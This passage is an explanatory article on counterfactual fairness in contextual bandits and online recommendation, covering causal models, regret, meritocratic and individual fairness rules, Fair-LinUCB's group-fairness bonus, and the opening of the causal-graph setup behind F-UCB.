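# Counterfactual fairness for individuals in sequential decisions and online recommendation

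## Contextual bandits, causal models and counterfactual fairness

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for predictors that are trained once on a fixed dataset and then used. A recommendation service instead adjusts after seeing the result of each recommendation, so its early users get recommendations based on very little data. Since 2021 a handful of researchers have tried to extend the criterion to such services by combining contextual bandits, which model learning by trial, with structural causal models, which model cause and effect.

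### Learning from one choice at a time

Suppose a service recommends one video to each user who opens its app. Each visit is a round, in which the system records the user's features, such as age, sex and the number of technology channels the user follows. It then picks one of the available videos, called arms, and receives a reward of 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 if not. The policy is the rule that turns a user's features into an arm, or into probabilities over arms. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) describes online recommendation in similar terms, with a purchase as its example of a reward.

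This is a bandit problem because the system learns the reward only for the arm it chose. If it shows a user a comedy, it doesn't learn how that user would have responded to a documentary. A system that always shows the video with the best average reward so far can therefore stop showing a good video because it happened to fail with its first three viewers. Exploration addresses this by choosing arms partly to learn their effects rather than to maximize immediate reward, but some users then get a worse video than the system could have chosen based on what it already knew.

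Regret measures the cost. Write r(x, a) for the expected reward when a user with features x gets arm a, let aₜ be the arm the system chose in round t, and let bₜ be the arm that a benchmark policy would have chosen. Then

Regret(T) = Σ [ r(xₜ, bₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

If the benchmark arm has a 0.60 chance of holding the user to the end and the system shows an arm with a 0.45 chance, the round adds 0.15 to the regret. Regret usually keeps rising with the number of rounds, T, so its growth rate matters. If it grows in proportion to T, the system never really learns. If it grows like the square root of T, it is on the order of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round, and the average loss per round keeps shrinking. Researchers call any growth slower than T sublinear.

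Huang and colleagues measure regret against the best policy overall, whether or not it is fair. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, measure it against the best arm that satisfies the fairness limit, so a system can have negative regret by choosing unfair arms with higher rewards. Regret figures under these two conventions are therefore not comparable.

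The standard way to decide when to explore is the upper confidence bound. For each arm, the system adds an allowance for uncertainty to its estimate of the expected reward, then chooses the arm with the highest total. In Huang and colleagues' version, the allowance is √(2·log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of earlier rounds in which the relevant variables took the same values, and δ is the accepted chance that the true mean lies above the bound. Suppose δ is 0.05, and the system has shown users of some type a documentary 400 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and a comedy 25 times, with an average of 0.45. The allowances are about 0.12 and 0.49, so the bounds are 0.72 and 0.94, and the next such user gets the comedy. If the comedy's average stays at 0.45, its bound drops below the documentary's only after about 81 showings in total. By then, some 56 further users will have been shown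 the worse video, and the rule doesn't take into account who they are.

### Causes and counterfactuals

To say how a user would have fared with a different sex, we need an account of what sex influences. A structural causal model describes these influences with equations. Kusner and colleagues, following Judea Pearl, define the model as a triple (U, V, F). U is a set of unobserved background variables, which act as noise and are not caused by any observed variable. V is the set of observed variables. F is a set of functions, one for each observed variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and the background variables that affect it. In the video service, one equation might compute the number of technology channels from sex and noise, and another might compute the reward from the channels, the user's age and the arm.

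An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. Suppose the service used to show documentaries mostly to retired people with free evenings. A high share of the users who saw a documentary would finish it, partly because they had the time. The quantity under do(arm = documentary) is the share who would finish if the service showed it to everybody, which a randomised trial would estimate. Huang and colleagues treat the policy as a "soft" intervention, which replaces the equation for the arm with a new rule instead of a constant. Changing a user's sex is a hard intervention, because it sets sex to a constant. Their counterfactual reward is the reward under both interventions for a user whose observed features are x.

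A counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom we already know some facts. Computing it takes three steps, for which Kusner and colleagues use Pearl's names.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what is known about the person.
2. Action: replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with the alternative value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, with the inferred noise kept as it was.

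Let X be the number of technology channels a user follows, and suppose that X = U + 1 for men and X = U for women, where the noise term U is the user's underlying interest in technology. The expected reward for a certain video is 0.1·X. If a man has X = 5, his U must be 4. If we change his sex and keep U at 4, X becomes 4. His expected reward is therefore 0.5, but it would be 0.4 if he were a woman. Here the observed facts determine U exactly. More often they only narrow it down, so the first step yields a probability distribution over U, which the third step uses in place of a single value.

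The answer depends on the equations, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge are a strong assumption, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. In the example, suppose that U is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the true equation for women is X = 10 − U instead of X = U. Women's values of X are still spread evenly between 0 and 10, so neither a survey of users nor a trial that somehow assigned sex at random could tell the two models apart. Yet the man with U = 4 would now have had X = 6 as a woman and an expected reward of 0.6, which reverses the sign of the gap. An engineer would probably find X = U more plausible, but would be relying on a judgement about the world rather than on the data. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating such models as provisional conjectures, to be revised if someone later measures a variable that was hidden.

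Some critics object to the idea of intervening on race or sex. Kusner and colleagues reply that such an intervention is shorthand for several more specific ones, each of which may be possible even if nobody could perform them all at once. For instance, researchers can intervene on how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomising the names on job applications.

### The definition of counterfactual fairness

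Write S for the sensitive attribute, X for the person's other observed features, and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. Let Ŷ(S←s) stand for the decision that results when an intervention sets the attribute to s. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

P( Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s ) = P( Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s )

for every decision y and every other value s′ that the attribute could take. In words: start from everything observed about this person, including the actual attribute, and infer the noise. The chance of each decision must then be the same whether the attribute keeps its actual value or takes another. Both sides condition on S = s. The right-hand side is about this man had he been a woman, not about women.

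The equality is between probabilities, so a policy that picks between two videos by coin toss can satisfy it even if the tosses would differ between the two worlds. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the same decision with probability one, but they preferred the looser version, partly because it was unclear to them that independent randomness is unfair.

An easy way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on variables that the sensitive attribute does not cause, directly or indirectly. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs is not enough, and can make decisions less fair. In Kusner and colleagues' example, an insurer predicts accidents. A driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer does not observe, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. People of one race buy red cars more often but have no more accidents. A linear prediction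 from car colour alone charges people of that race more. A linear prediction from colour and race together is fair, because the coefficient on race exactly cancels the part of car colour that race explains, leaving a multiple of the unobserved aggressiveness.

Kusner and colleagues also tested the definition on survey records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. They assumed that race and sex affect both, so a fair predictor could not use any observed feature directly. One fair predictor inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable behind the scores, and the other used the part of each score that race and sex do not predict. The fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with root mean squared errors of 0.929 and 0.918, against 0.873 for a predictor that used every feature and 0.894 for one that omitted only race and sex. To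 check these two ordinary predictors for unfairness, they assumed that their own causal model was true and changed race and sex within it. The predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, because the fitted model contained only a very weak link from sex to the scores. A different causal model could have led to a different conclusion about the same predictors.

Older criteria compare people with other people. Demographic parity requires the same rate of each decision in every group, so, for example, men and women must get loans equally often. Equality of opportunity requires this only among people whose true outcome is good, such as those who would repay. Both are group criteria, and both can hold even when particular individuals would have done better or worse if their sex were different. Another rule, usually called individual fairness, requires similar decisions for similar people,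 so someone has to choose a measure of similarity. By the obvious measure, the number of channels followed, a man who follows five technology channels is similar to a woman who follows five. But under the equations above, he would have followed four if he were a woman, so the woman who follows five has a stronger underlying interest than he does.

### Recomputing features or holding them fixed

Kusner and colleagues place the requirement on the decision. Researchers can also place it on the expected reward, as Huang and colleagues did when they moved the idea to bandits. Their counterfactual gap for a policy π and a user with features x is

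Δ = E[ R(π, s⁺) | x ] − E[ R(π, s⁻) | x ],

where R(π, s⁺) is the reward when π selects the arm and an intervention sets the sensitive attribute to s⁺, and s⁻ is its other value. They call the policy fair to this user if Δ is zero, and τ-fair if the absolute value of Δ is at most τ, the fairness threshold. A round in which it exceeds τ is a violation. The two placements can disagree, since one video may benefit a man and his counterfactual self unequally, and two different videos may benefit them equally. In neither world does the system observe the gap: it sees one reward, for one arm, under the user's actual attribute, and has to infer the rest.

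For the man with X = 5, recomputing X after changing his sex gives a gap of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is a violation under a threshold of 0.05. If the analyst instead changes his sex but holds X at the observed 5, the gap is zero, because the reward depends only on X and is 0.5 either way. Whether the round counts as a violation therefore depends on whether the analyst recomputes X.

Which convention is right depends on whether the attribute's influence on the feature is itself objectionable. Kusner and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted less often overall, largely because they applied to more competitive courses. Anyone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own will want to hold it fixed and look only for discrimination beyond it. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-dependent version of their definition, in which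 the analyst lists the causal routes that count as unfair and leaves features off those routes at their observed values. In the law school data, by contrast, they judged that test scores carry social bias that a fair predictor should remove. Holding X fixed seems reasonable if men follow one more technology channel out of taste, but if the service spent years pushing such channels at boys, it would hide the influence a critic objects to.

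Holding features fixed can also be the stricter choice. Kusner and colleagues use an equation much like the one above, X = S + U, to show how comparing people who share a value of X can mislead. Suppose the reward is 0.1·U, so it depends on underlying interest and not on the channels. Our man has U = 4 and gets 0.4 whatever his sex, so the counterfactual gap is zero. But a woman observed with X = 5 has U = 5 and gets 0.5. An analyst who uses the records of such women to estimate his reward "as a woman with X = 5" therefore reports a gap of 0.1. The error arises because U affects both the feature and the reward. Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise terms of different variables are independent.

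The bandit papers use different conventions. Huang and colleagues' main formula changes the sensitive attribute and leaves the user's other features as observed, which is harmless if the attribute does not cause them, a condition they state. They recompute features that arise after the recommendation, such as the user's feedback on relevance. Where the attribute does cause some of the user's features, they give only a lower and an upper bound on the counterfactual reward, found by considering all possible values of those features. If X can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the bounds for the man in the example are 0 and 1, which give no information. Knowing the equation for X narrows both bounds to 0.4.

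Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, hold more variables fixed. In their main example, an employer observes a job applicant's sensitive attribute, some features that may share hidden causes with it, and some intermediate features that it influences. The gap compares expected rewards under two values of the attribute, with both sets of features held at their observed values. If sex has affected an applicant's work experience, the gap excludes that influence. Chen and colleagues note that this is a different causal quantity from the one Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Their gap is an average effect among people with the same features, while the 2017 definition concerns the effect on people who actually have the attribute value in question.

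Huh and colleagues treat the counterfactual features as known inputs, so their theory works with either convention. But in the experiment they adapted from the 2025 hiring paper, they use the three-step procedure, flipping the attribute and recomputing the intermediate feature with the same noise. A fairness threshold of, say, 0.05 therefore means different things under the two definitions, and an algorithm that meets it under one may violate it under the other.

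In *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Chen, Tian and Quinn avoid picking a single number by measuring three effects separately: the direct effect of the attribute on the reward, the indirect effect through intermediate features, and the spurious effect, an association that comes from shared causes and not from the attribute itself. The man's gap of 0.1 is entirely indirect. An analyst who thinks his extra channel is nobody's fault could accept the indirect effect and still forbid any direct effect.

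## Fairness in every round before causal models (2016–2020)

In 2016, bandit researchers began to require fairness in every round, five years before they used causal models to define it. Most of the early work concerns lenders, employers and universities that choose among applicants. The applicants are the arms, and the system may give one of them a worse chance than a rival who is no better. In recommendation, the arms are videos or products, and the user is the one who may be treated unfairly. Fair-LinUCB, a 2020 algorithm, required fairness for users, but only in the average rewards of whole groups.

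### Never favouring a worse applicant

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, consider a lender that sees k applicants in each round, one from each of k populations, and lends to one of them. An applicant's quality is the expected reward from lending to that person. It depends on the contents of the application, through a function that may differ between populations and that the lender has to learn. An algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of applicants i and j:

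πᵢ > πⱼ only if i's expected reward is higher than j's,

where πᵢ is the probability of choosing i. So the lender may never give a worse applicant the better chance, and it must give two equally good applicants the same chance. This rule became known as meritocratic fairness. It is a per-round guarantee, and it doesn't require equal lending rates across populations.

A lender who already knew every applicant's quality could follow the fairness rule without losing any returns, since choosing the best applicant is both fair and optimal. The rule reduces returns when the lender still has to learn who is better. In the video example above, the upper confidence bound rule chose the comedy because it had tried it less often, even though the documentary had the higher average. If the videos were loan applicants and those averages were accurate, the lender would have turned down the better applicant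 to learn about the worse one.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, handles the simplest case, in which each arm has a fixed mean reward and no other features. It keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average observed reward, wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true mean in every round. While two intervals overlap, either arm could be the better one, so the algorithm has to choose both with equal probability to avoid favouring the worse arm.

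Suppose the intervals for three arms are 0.55 to 0.75 for A, 0.40 to 0.60 for B, and 0.25 to 0.45 for C. A overlaps B and B overlaps C, so each pair must have the same probability of being chosen. A and C must then have the same probability too, although the lender is already confident that A is better than C. FairBandits finds the arm with the highest upper bound, chooses at random among all arms connected to it by a chain of overlaps, and permanently drops the rest. If more data narrowed B's interval to between 0.48 and 0.58, B would no longer overlap C, and FairBandits would drop C.

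The regret comes from these chains. After t rounds, each of k surviving arms has been played about t/k times, so its interval is roughly √(k/t) wide, ignoring logarithms. A chain of k intervals can therefore connect the best arm to one that is worse by k·√(k/t). Summing this loss over T rounds gives regret on the order of √(k³T). The average loss per round becomes small only after about k³ rounds, compared with about k for an ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm. With 100 arms, that means a million rounds instead of 100, up to constants and logarithms.

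Joseph and colleagues also proved that no fair algorithm can avoid the k³ dependence. In their hard case, the possible mean rewards run from about 1/3 to 2/3 in steps of 1/(3k), and a separate coin toss for each arm decides whether its mean is its own assigned value or the next one up. Any two neighbouring arms then have a one-in-four chance of being exactly equal. The lender needs on the order of k² observations of an arm to tell which of the two values it has. Until then it has to choose all k arms equally often, so it needs on the order of k³ rounds. It earns about 1/2 per round during that time, while the best arm would earn at least 2/3. The same lower bound applies to a weaker rule that only requires equal chances for equally good applicants.

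When applicants have features, the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs depends on how those features determine quality. Joseph and colleagues relate fair learning to "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". They show how to convert such a learner into a fair bandit algorithm, and vice versa. If quality is a linear function of the features, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of features. It can grow exponentially if quality depends on meeting every item on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults, even though that problem is easy without the fairness rule.

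*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) improved the guarantees for linear rewards and extended the rule to infinitely many options. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to groups, defining an applicant's merit as their rank within their own sensitive group.

### An auditor who reports violations

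Meritocratic fairness equates merit with whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximise. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, point out that the two can conflict. A university might want to make up for past discrimination by favouring applicants from a disadvantaged group, even if it expects them to get lower grades. They therefore return to individual fairness, the rule of similar decisions for similar people, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. For applicants i and j in the same round, it requires

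|πᵢ − πⱼ| ≤ D(i, j),

where D measures how different the two applicants are in the respects that ought to matter.

Few people could write down a formula for D, so Gillen and colleagues assume only that an auditor can recognise unfair treatment when they see it. Each round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm sees the features of k applicants.
2. It sets a probability for each applicant and draws one.
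3. It observes the reward for that applicant only.
4. The auditor names every pair whose probabilities differ by more than D allows, but does not report by how much.

Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.10 and the algorithm chooses them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30. When the auditor names the pair, the algorithm learns that their distance is less than 0.20, the difference between the two probabilities, but not its exact value.

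To learn from such reports, Gillen and colleagues assume that D is a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance after a fixed linear transformation that may stretch some features and ignore others. With d features, the squared distance is a linear function of d² unknown numbers, so the algorithm can improve its guesses from one round to the next. In each round it chooses the probabilities that maximise an optimistic estimate of the reward, subject to its guessed distances. A complaint means that its guess for that pair was too large. If the auditor does not object, the algorithm can conclude that the guess was not too large only if it used the full allowance for that pair. Otherwise it learns nothing about the guess and leaves it unchanged.

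The guessing procedure can make only a limited number of large errors in rounds where it gets feedback, and every serious violation counts toward that limit. The number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is therefore at most on the order of k²d²·log(d/ε), however long the process runs. Regret, measured against the best policy that obeys the fairness rule, is on the order of d√T plus k²d²·log T, up to further logarithms. That regret bound requires ε to shrink like 1/T, so the bound on violations grows with the logarithm of T, roughly doubling when T goes from 10,000 to 100 million.

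This result is strong for long runs but weak for short ones. With ten applicants and ten features, k²d² is 10,000, so the bound allows a violation in every one of the first 10,000 rounds unless the hidden constant is small. It also doesn't guarantee fairness in every round, because the algorithm may treat some applicants unfairly while it learns which applicants the auditor considers similar.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022; first released in 2020) drops the assumption about the form of D. It requires only that D is never negative and doesn't depend on the order of the two people. D may even change between rounds, and the auditor has to report only one violating pair when there are several. In exchange, after the learner scores a batch of k people in each round, it sees the true outcome for all of them, so this is no longer a bandit problem.

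Their method turns each complaint into artificial training data. If the auditor objects that one person's score is too far above another's, the learner adds C copies of the higher-scored person labelled as a rejection and C copies of the lower-scored person labelled as an acceptance. Training an ordinary learning algorithm on this data moves the two scores closer together. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of people per batch and ε is the difference between the violation size that triggers a complaint and the stricter limit that the benchmark policy must meet. With nine people per batch and an ε of 0.1, each complaint adds at least 100 copies of each person.

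Bechavod and colleagues give bounds on the order of √T for both regret and the number of rounds with violations, but the bound on violations needs a further assumption. The learner minimises a combination of prediction errors and unfairness. If it predicts much better than the best fair policy in rounds without complaints, its lower error there can offset violations in other rounds. Bechavod and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier version of the proof. In the corrected version, they assume that it doesn't happen and argue that this is plausible if, for instance, the auditor's idea of similarity fits the prediction task well.

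Later bounds are looser. In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod (2024) proved √T regret with violations on the order of T^(3/4), and presented this as an improvement on the best earlier bounds for computationally efficient algorithms. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a T^(3/4) bound allows 1,000 violations, while a √T bound would allow 100. The method also accepts reports from any number of auditors, provided that another objection never cancels a complaint.

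A bank usually learns who repays only among the people who got a loan. Bechavod and Roth addressed this in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022), using panels of auditors. For the same problem, Bechavod later obtained regret of T^(2/3) and fairness violations of T^(5/6) over T rounds, or about 460 and 2,150 for 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. Both bounds are worse with this limited feedback.

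### Comparing people who arrive at different times

Gillen and colleagues apply their fairness rule only to applicants in the same round, so that an algorithm can improve without being tied to choices it made when it knew nothing. They also note that if the rule applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of violations.

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, study that problem for decisions such as loan amounts, where everyone agrees that more is better, and assume a known measure of similarity. Fairness across time requires that similar people get similar amounts whenever they arrive. For example, a bank may enter a new market, observe only each applicant's age, and not know whether default becomes more or less likely with age. Whatever it lends its first 18-year-old, it must lend every later one. Any amount it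 picks will be wrong under one of the two possibilities, and if that possibility is true, the bank must keep repeating the mistake. Regret then grows in proportion to T, except in trivial cases.

Their alternative, fairness in hindsight, compares each person only with those who came earlier. If x(t) is the amount given in round t, then for every earlier round s,

x(t) ≥ x(s) − K·D(t, s),

where K sets how strict the rule is. Two identical applicants are at distance zero, so the later one must get at least as much as the earlier one, and may get more. Gupta and Kamble compare this with legal precedent, which binds later rulings but doesn't reopen old ones.

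Their algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, gives everyone the same small amount ε until the data clearly favour one of a finite list of candidate models. It then applies the best fair rule for that model, never giving anyone less than ε. If ε is large, the bank must keep lending that much to people who are likely to default, but a small ε slows learning because few people default on tiny loans, whatever their age. If the information per loan shrinks like ε^M, exploration takes about ε^(−M) rounds, and each later round adds about ε to the regret. Balancing the two gives regret on the order of T^(M/(M+1)), up to a logarithm, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. With M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is on the order of √T and ε is 1 per cent of the maximum loan.

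Fairness in hindsight thus holds in every round, but mostly because its definition permits unequal treatment during exploration. An early applicant may get 1 per cent of the maximum and an identical later applicant all of it, and Gupta and Kamble count both decisions as fair. The definition therefore does not address the objection that early users are worse off while the algorithm learns.

A paper from November 2026 continues the line with a stricter rule. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a choice between two arms, such as giving a treatment or withholding it. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x gets arm 1. In every round, the policy must satisfy

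|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for all possible pairs of people, whether or not either of them ever arrives. If L is 5, two people whose features are 0.02 apart can differ in their chances by at most 0.10.

Without this limit, the best policy gives arm 1 to everyone on one side of a boundary and arm 2 to everyone on the other. The limit forces the probability of each arm to change gradually between 0 and 1, within 1/L of the boundary on either side. The share of people in that band is on the order of 1/L, and each of them loses at most an amount on the order of 1/L by getting the worse arm. The average loss per round is therefore on the order of 1/L², so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter.

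Xue and colleagues assume the distance measure is known in advance, so they need no auditor. Their main algorithm starts by deciding every case by coin toss, which is trivially fair, and then recomputes the best fair policy each time the number of rounds has doubled. Every policy it uses satisfies the fairness limit exactly. With up to three features, regret against the best fair policy is on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. With d ≥ 4 features, it is on the order of T^((d−2)/(d−1)), and they prove that no algorithm can do better under one common distance measure. With ten features the exponent is 8/9, so the average regret per round falls very slowly. The problem is hard because the best way to spread the change in probability depends on how many people lie near each part of the boundary, which the algorithm has to learn even if it already knows the rewards.

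The limit applies to one policy at a time, so when the policy changes, a later user can get a different probability than an identical earlier user did. This lets Xue and colleagues avoid the regret that is inevitable when fairness must hold across time.

### Fairness to arms and fairness to users

In the work of Joseph and colleagues and of Gillen and colleagues, the arms represent the people who need protection. On a video service, their rules would protect the videos. Meritocratic fairness would stop the service from favouring the comedy over the better documentary, but it would not limit how much worse one user fares than another.

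Protecting the arms can be a sensible aim when artists or sellers depend on being seen. In *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) explicitly seek fairness for the arms, not the incoming users. In their example, a website promotes new albums on its front page. An ordinary bandit algorithm eventually shows only the album with the highest click rate, even if another is almost as good, and meritocratic fairness allows this. Wang and colleagues instead make each album's share of exposure proportional to its merit. If merit is the click rate, two albums with rates of 30 and 28 per cent get about 52 and 48 per cent of the exposure.

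The rules of Gupta and Kamble, Bechavod and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues protect the person who receives the decision, but they aren't counterfactual because they compare people by their observed features. Suppose Xue and colleagues' features include sex, coded as 0 or 1. If L is 1, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical can have probabilities of 0 and 1. If the distance measure gives sex no weight, they must have equal probabilities, so the policy ignores sex. But as the car insurance example showed, ignoring an attribute doesn't remove its influence through other features. An equal chance of each arm also doesn't ensure an equal expected reward.

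### Equal average rewards for men and women

*Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) applies its fairness requirement to what users gain from recommendations. Its example is a service that recommends educational videos, where the reward is the improvement in a student's performance. Alice and Bob are both in ninth grade with a grade point average of 2.6, and their profiles differ only in gender. The service shows Alice a four-minute video with a female speaker, and her reward is 0.60. It shows Bob a six-minute video with a male speaker, and his reward is 0.80. Both videos have a rating of 4.3. Showing videos with male and female speakers equally often wouldn't address the difference in reward. Huang and co-author Xintao Wu went on to write the 2021 paper that brought counterfactual fairness to bandits.

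The example is about two individuals, but the definition is a group criterion. It requires the expected mean reward of all men so far to equal that of all women so far, within a tolerance τ. The fairness threshold in the counterfactual definition instead limits the gap for a single user.

Fair-LinUCB modifies LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes the expected reward is a linear function of user and video features. LinUCB estimates the coefficients from past rewards and then applies the upper confidence bound rule. To each arm's estimate and uncertainty allowance, Fair-LinUCB adds a third term based on running averages. It tracks the mean reward of men and of women over all rounds, and also the mean reward of men and of women for each arm separately. For arm a, let Δₐ be the men's average minus the women's average. Then

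Fₐ = −Δₐ if men are ahead overall, and Fₐ = +Δₐ if women are ahead.

So Fₐ is positive for arms that have favoured the group that is behind. The score of arm a is

estimated reward + α·wₐ + (γ/2)·α·w_min·(Fₐ + 1),

where wₐ measures the uncertainty about arm a for this user, w_min is the smallest such value among the arms, α sets the amount of exploration, and γ sets the weight on fairness. Although the authors call the last term a penalty, it is never negative. Arms that widen the gap get a smaller bonus.

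Suppose men average 0.80 overall and women 0.74. Video A has averaged 0.85 for men and 0.65 for women, so its F is −0.20. Video B has averaged 0.70 for men and 0.78 for women, so its F is +0.08. If α·w_min is 0.10 and γ is 3, video A gets a bonus of 0.12 and video B gets 0.162. Video B wins if its score was no more than 0.04 behind video A's before the bonuses.

Fₐ doesn't depend on who the current user is. While men are ahead, video B gets its larger bonus for male users too, although men have gained less from it. The gap can therefore close through worse recommendations for men as well as better ones for women.

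Huang and colleagues prove a regret bound on the order of d√T·log T, where d is the number of features. LinUCB's whole bound is multiplied by a factor of 2, and theirs adds an upper limit on γ to that factor. With γ = 3, their bound is two and a half times as large as LinUCB's, although they describe it as worse by only an additive constant.

They don't prove a bound on the difference between the groups, and the regret bound implies that a difference can persist. The benchmark is the best arm for each user, with no fairness requirement. If regret against it grows more slowly than T, and both groups keep arriving in steady proportions, each group's average reward approaches what the best arms would give it. If the best arms benefit men more than women, the averages will stay unequal in the long run. The formula also implies this, because the fairness bonus is proportional to w_min, which shrinks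 as the algorithm becomes more certain.

Huang and colleagues found no public dataset that fitted the problem, so they ran simulations with records from the Adult census dataset as students and YouTube videos as arms. They assigned the speakers' genders themselves. The algorithms learned on 1,500 men and 1,500 women and kept learning during a test on 1,000 of each. The simulation assumed that students benefit from a speaker of their own gender. The reward was 0.3 times the video's rating, plus 0.4 times the student's education level, plus 0.3 if the speaker and the student had the same gender.

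With 30 male and 70 female speakers, LinUCB gave women an average reward of 0.839 and men 0.802. Fair-LinUCB with γ = 3 gave both groups 0.819. Its average shortfall from the best possible recommendation, or utility loss, was 0.052, against 0.050 for LinUCB. Removing gender and the features most correlated with it, such as being a husband, from LinUCB's inputs only reduced the difference between the groups from 0.037 to 0.035.

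The result depends heavily on γ. Raising it from 0 to 2 reduced the difference from 0.037 to 0.004 and the utility loss from 0.050 to 0.035. The utility loss probably fell because LinUCB had not yet learned to show men the videos that suited them, and the bonus for those videos helped. At γ = 4 the difference was zero, but the utility loss rose to 0.081.

The authors also varied the mix of speakers while keeping γ at 3.

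| Male : female speakers | Algorithm | Men's mean reward | Women's mean reward | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 : 30 | LinUCB | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.061 |
| 70 : 30 | Fair-LinUCB | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.087 |
| 50 : 50 | LinUCB | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.053 |
| 50 : 50 | Fair-LinUCB | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.162 |
| 30 : 70 | LinUCB | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.050 |
| 30 : 70 | Fair-LinUCB | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.052 |

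With equal numbers of male and female speakers, the two groups' averages under LinUCB differed by only 0.012. Fair-LinUCB removed this difference by making men worse off by 0.115 and women by 0.103. It also left both groups worse off when most speakers were male. The group that had been behind gained only when most speakers were female. According to the paper, a different γ might have reduced the losses in the other two cases, but it offers no method for choosing γ in advance and leaves this to future work.

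The order in which users arrive also affects the gap between men and women. With mostly male speakers, LinUCB's test averages were 0.822 for men and 0.816 for women when all the women came first in training, but 0.834 for men and 0.795 for women when all the men came first. Fair-LinUCB gave men and women the same average in both cases, 0.802 with women first and 0.789 with men first.

Even if women and men had equal averages, Alice could get 0.60 and Bob 0.80, as long as other women did better than other men. In 2020, Huang and colleagues listed fairness for individuals as future work. Researchers later counted how often Fair-LinUCB treats individual users unfairly.

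## The first bandit algorithm with a counterfactual limit in each round (2021)

In 2021, Huang and colleagues proposed F-UCB, an algorithm that limits the counterfactual gap for each user in each round, rather than the difference between group averages. It shows a video only if its estimates show with high confidence that the user's expected reward would be about the same if their sex were different. The designer has to supply a causal graph, which the algorithm uses to make these estimates from limited data.

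### The policy as part of a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing of a structural causal model, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The graph for F-UCB has four groups of variables: user features X, arm features A, intermediate features I and the reward R. In the video service, X might contain the user's sex and age, and A might contain the video's topic and length. The intermediate feature I could be whether the user rates the video as relevant, and R could be whether they finish it. Arrows run from X, A and I to R, and from A to I.

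An arrow also runs from X to A, because the service picks videos according to the user's features. This arrow represents the policy, and each policy update is a soft intervention on A. A hard intervention would show everybody the same video, so it can't describe a policy that treats users differently.

The expected reward of a policy π for a user with features x then splits into two parts:

E[ R(π) | x ] = Σ π(a | x) · E[ R(a) | x ], summed over arms a.

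Here π(a | x) is the chance that the policy picks arm a, and R(a) is the reward if the service shows a. Only π(a | x) changes when the policy changes, so the system can keep using rewards it observed under earlier policies. Huang and colleagues also point out that this description covers deterministic and random policies and doesn't require a linear reward, which Fair-LinUCB assumes.

### Learning from fewer combinations

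The simplest way to estimate E[R(a) | x] is to average the rewards from earlier rounds in which the same type of user saw the same type of video. With many features, few rounds match. Huang and colleagues therefore use d-separation, a rule for identifying from a causal graph which variables stop being informative once we know certain others.

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables W blocks a path in either of two cases:

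- The path contains a chain i → m → j or a fork i ← m → j, and m is in W.
- The path contains a collider i → m ← j, and W contains neither m nor anything that m affects.

If W blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. Once we know W, neither variable tells us anything more about the other.

If a video's topic affects whether people finish it only by changing how relevant they find it, the three variables form a chain. Once we know how relevant a user found the video, its topic doesn't help us predict whether they will finish. In the earlier example of retired viewers, free evenings formed a fork because they influenced both who saw documentaries and who finished them. In a collider, two causes share an effect. A user's interests are unrelated to how well a video is made, but both affect how relevant the user rates it, so if they rate a badly made video as relevant, we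 can guess that they care about the topic.

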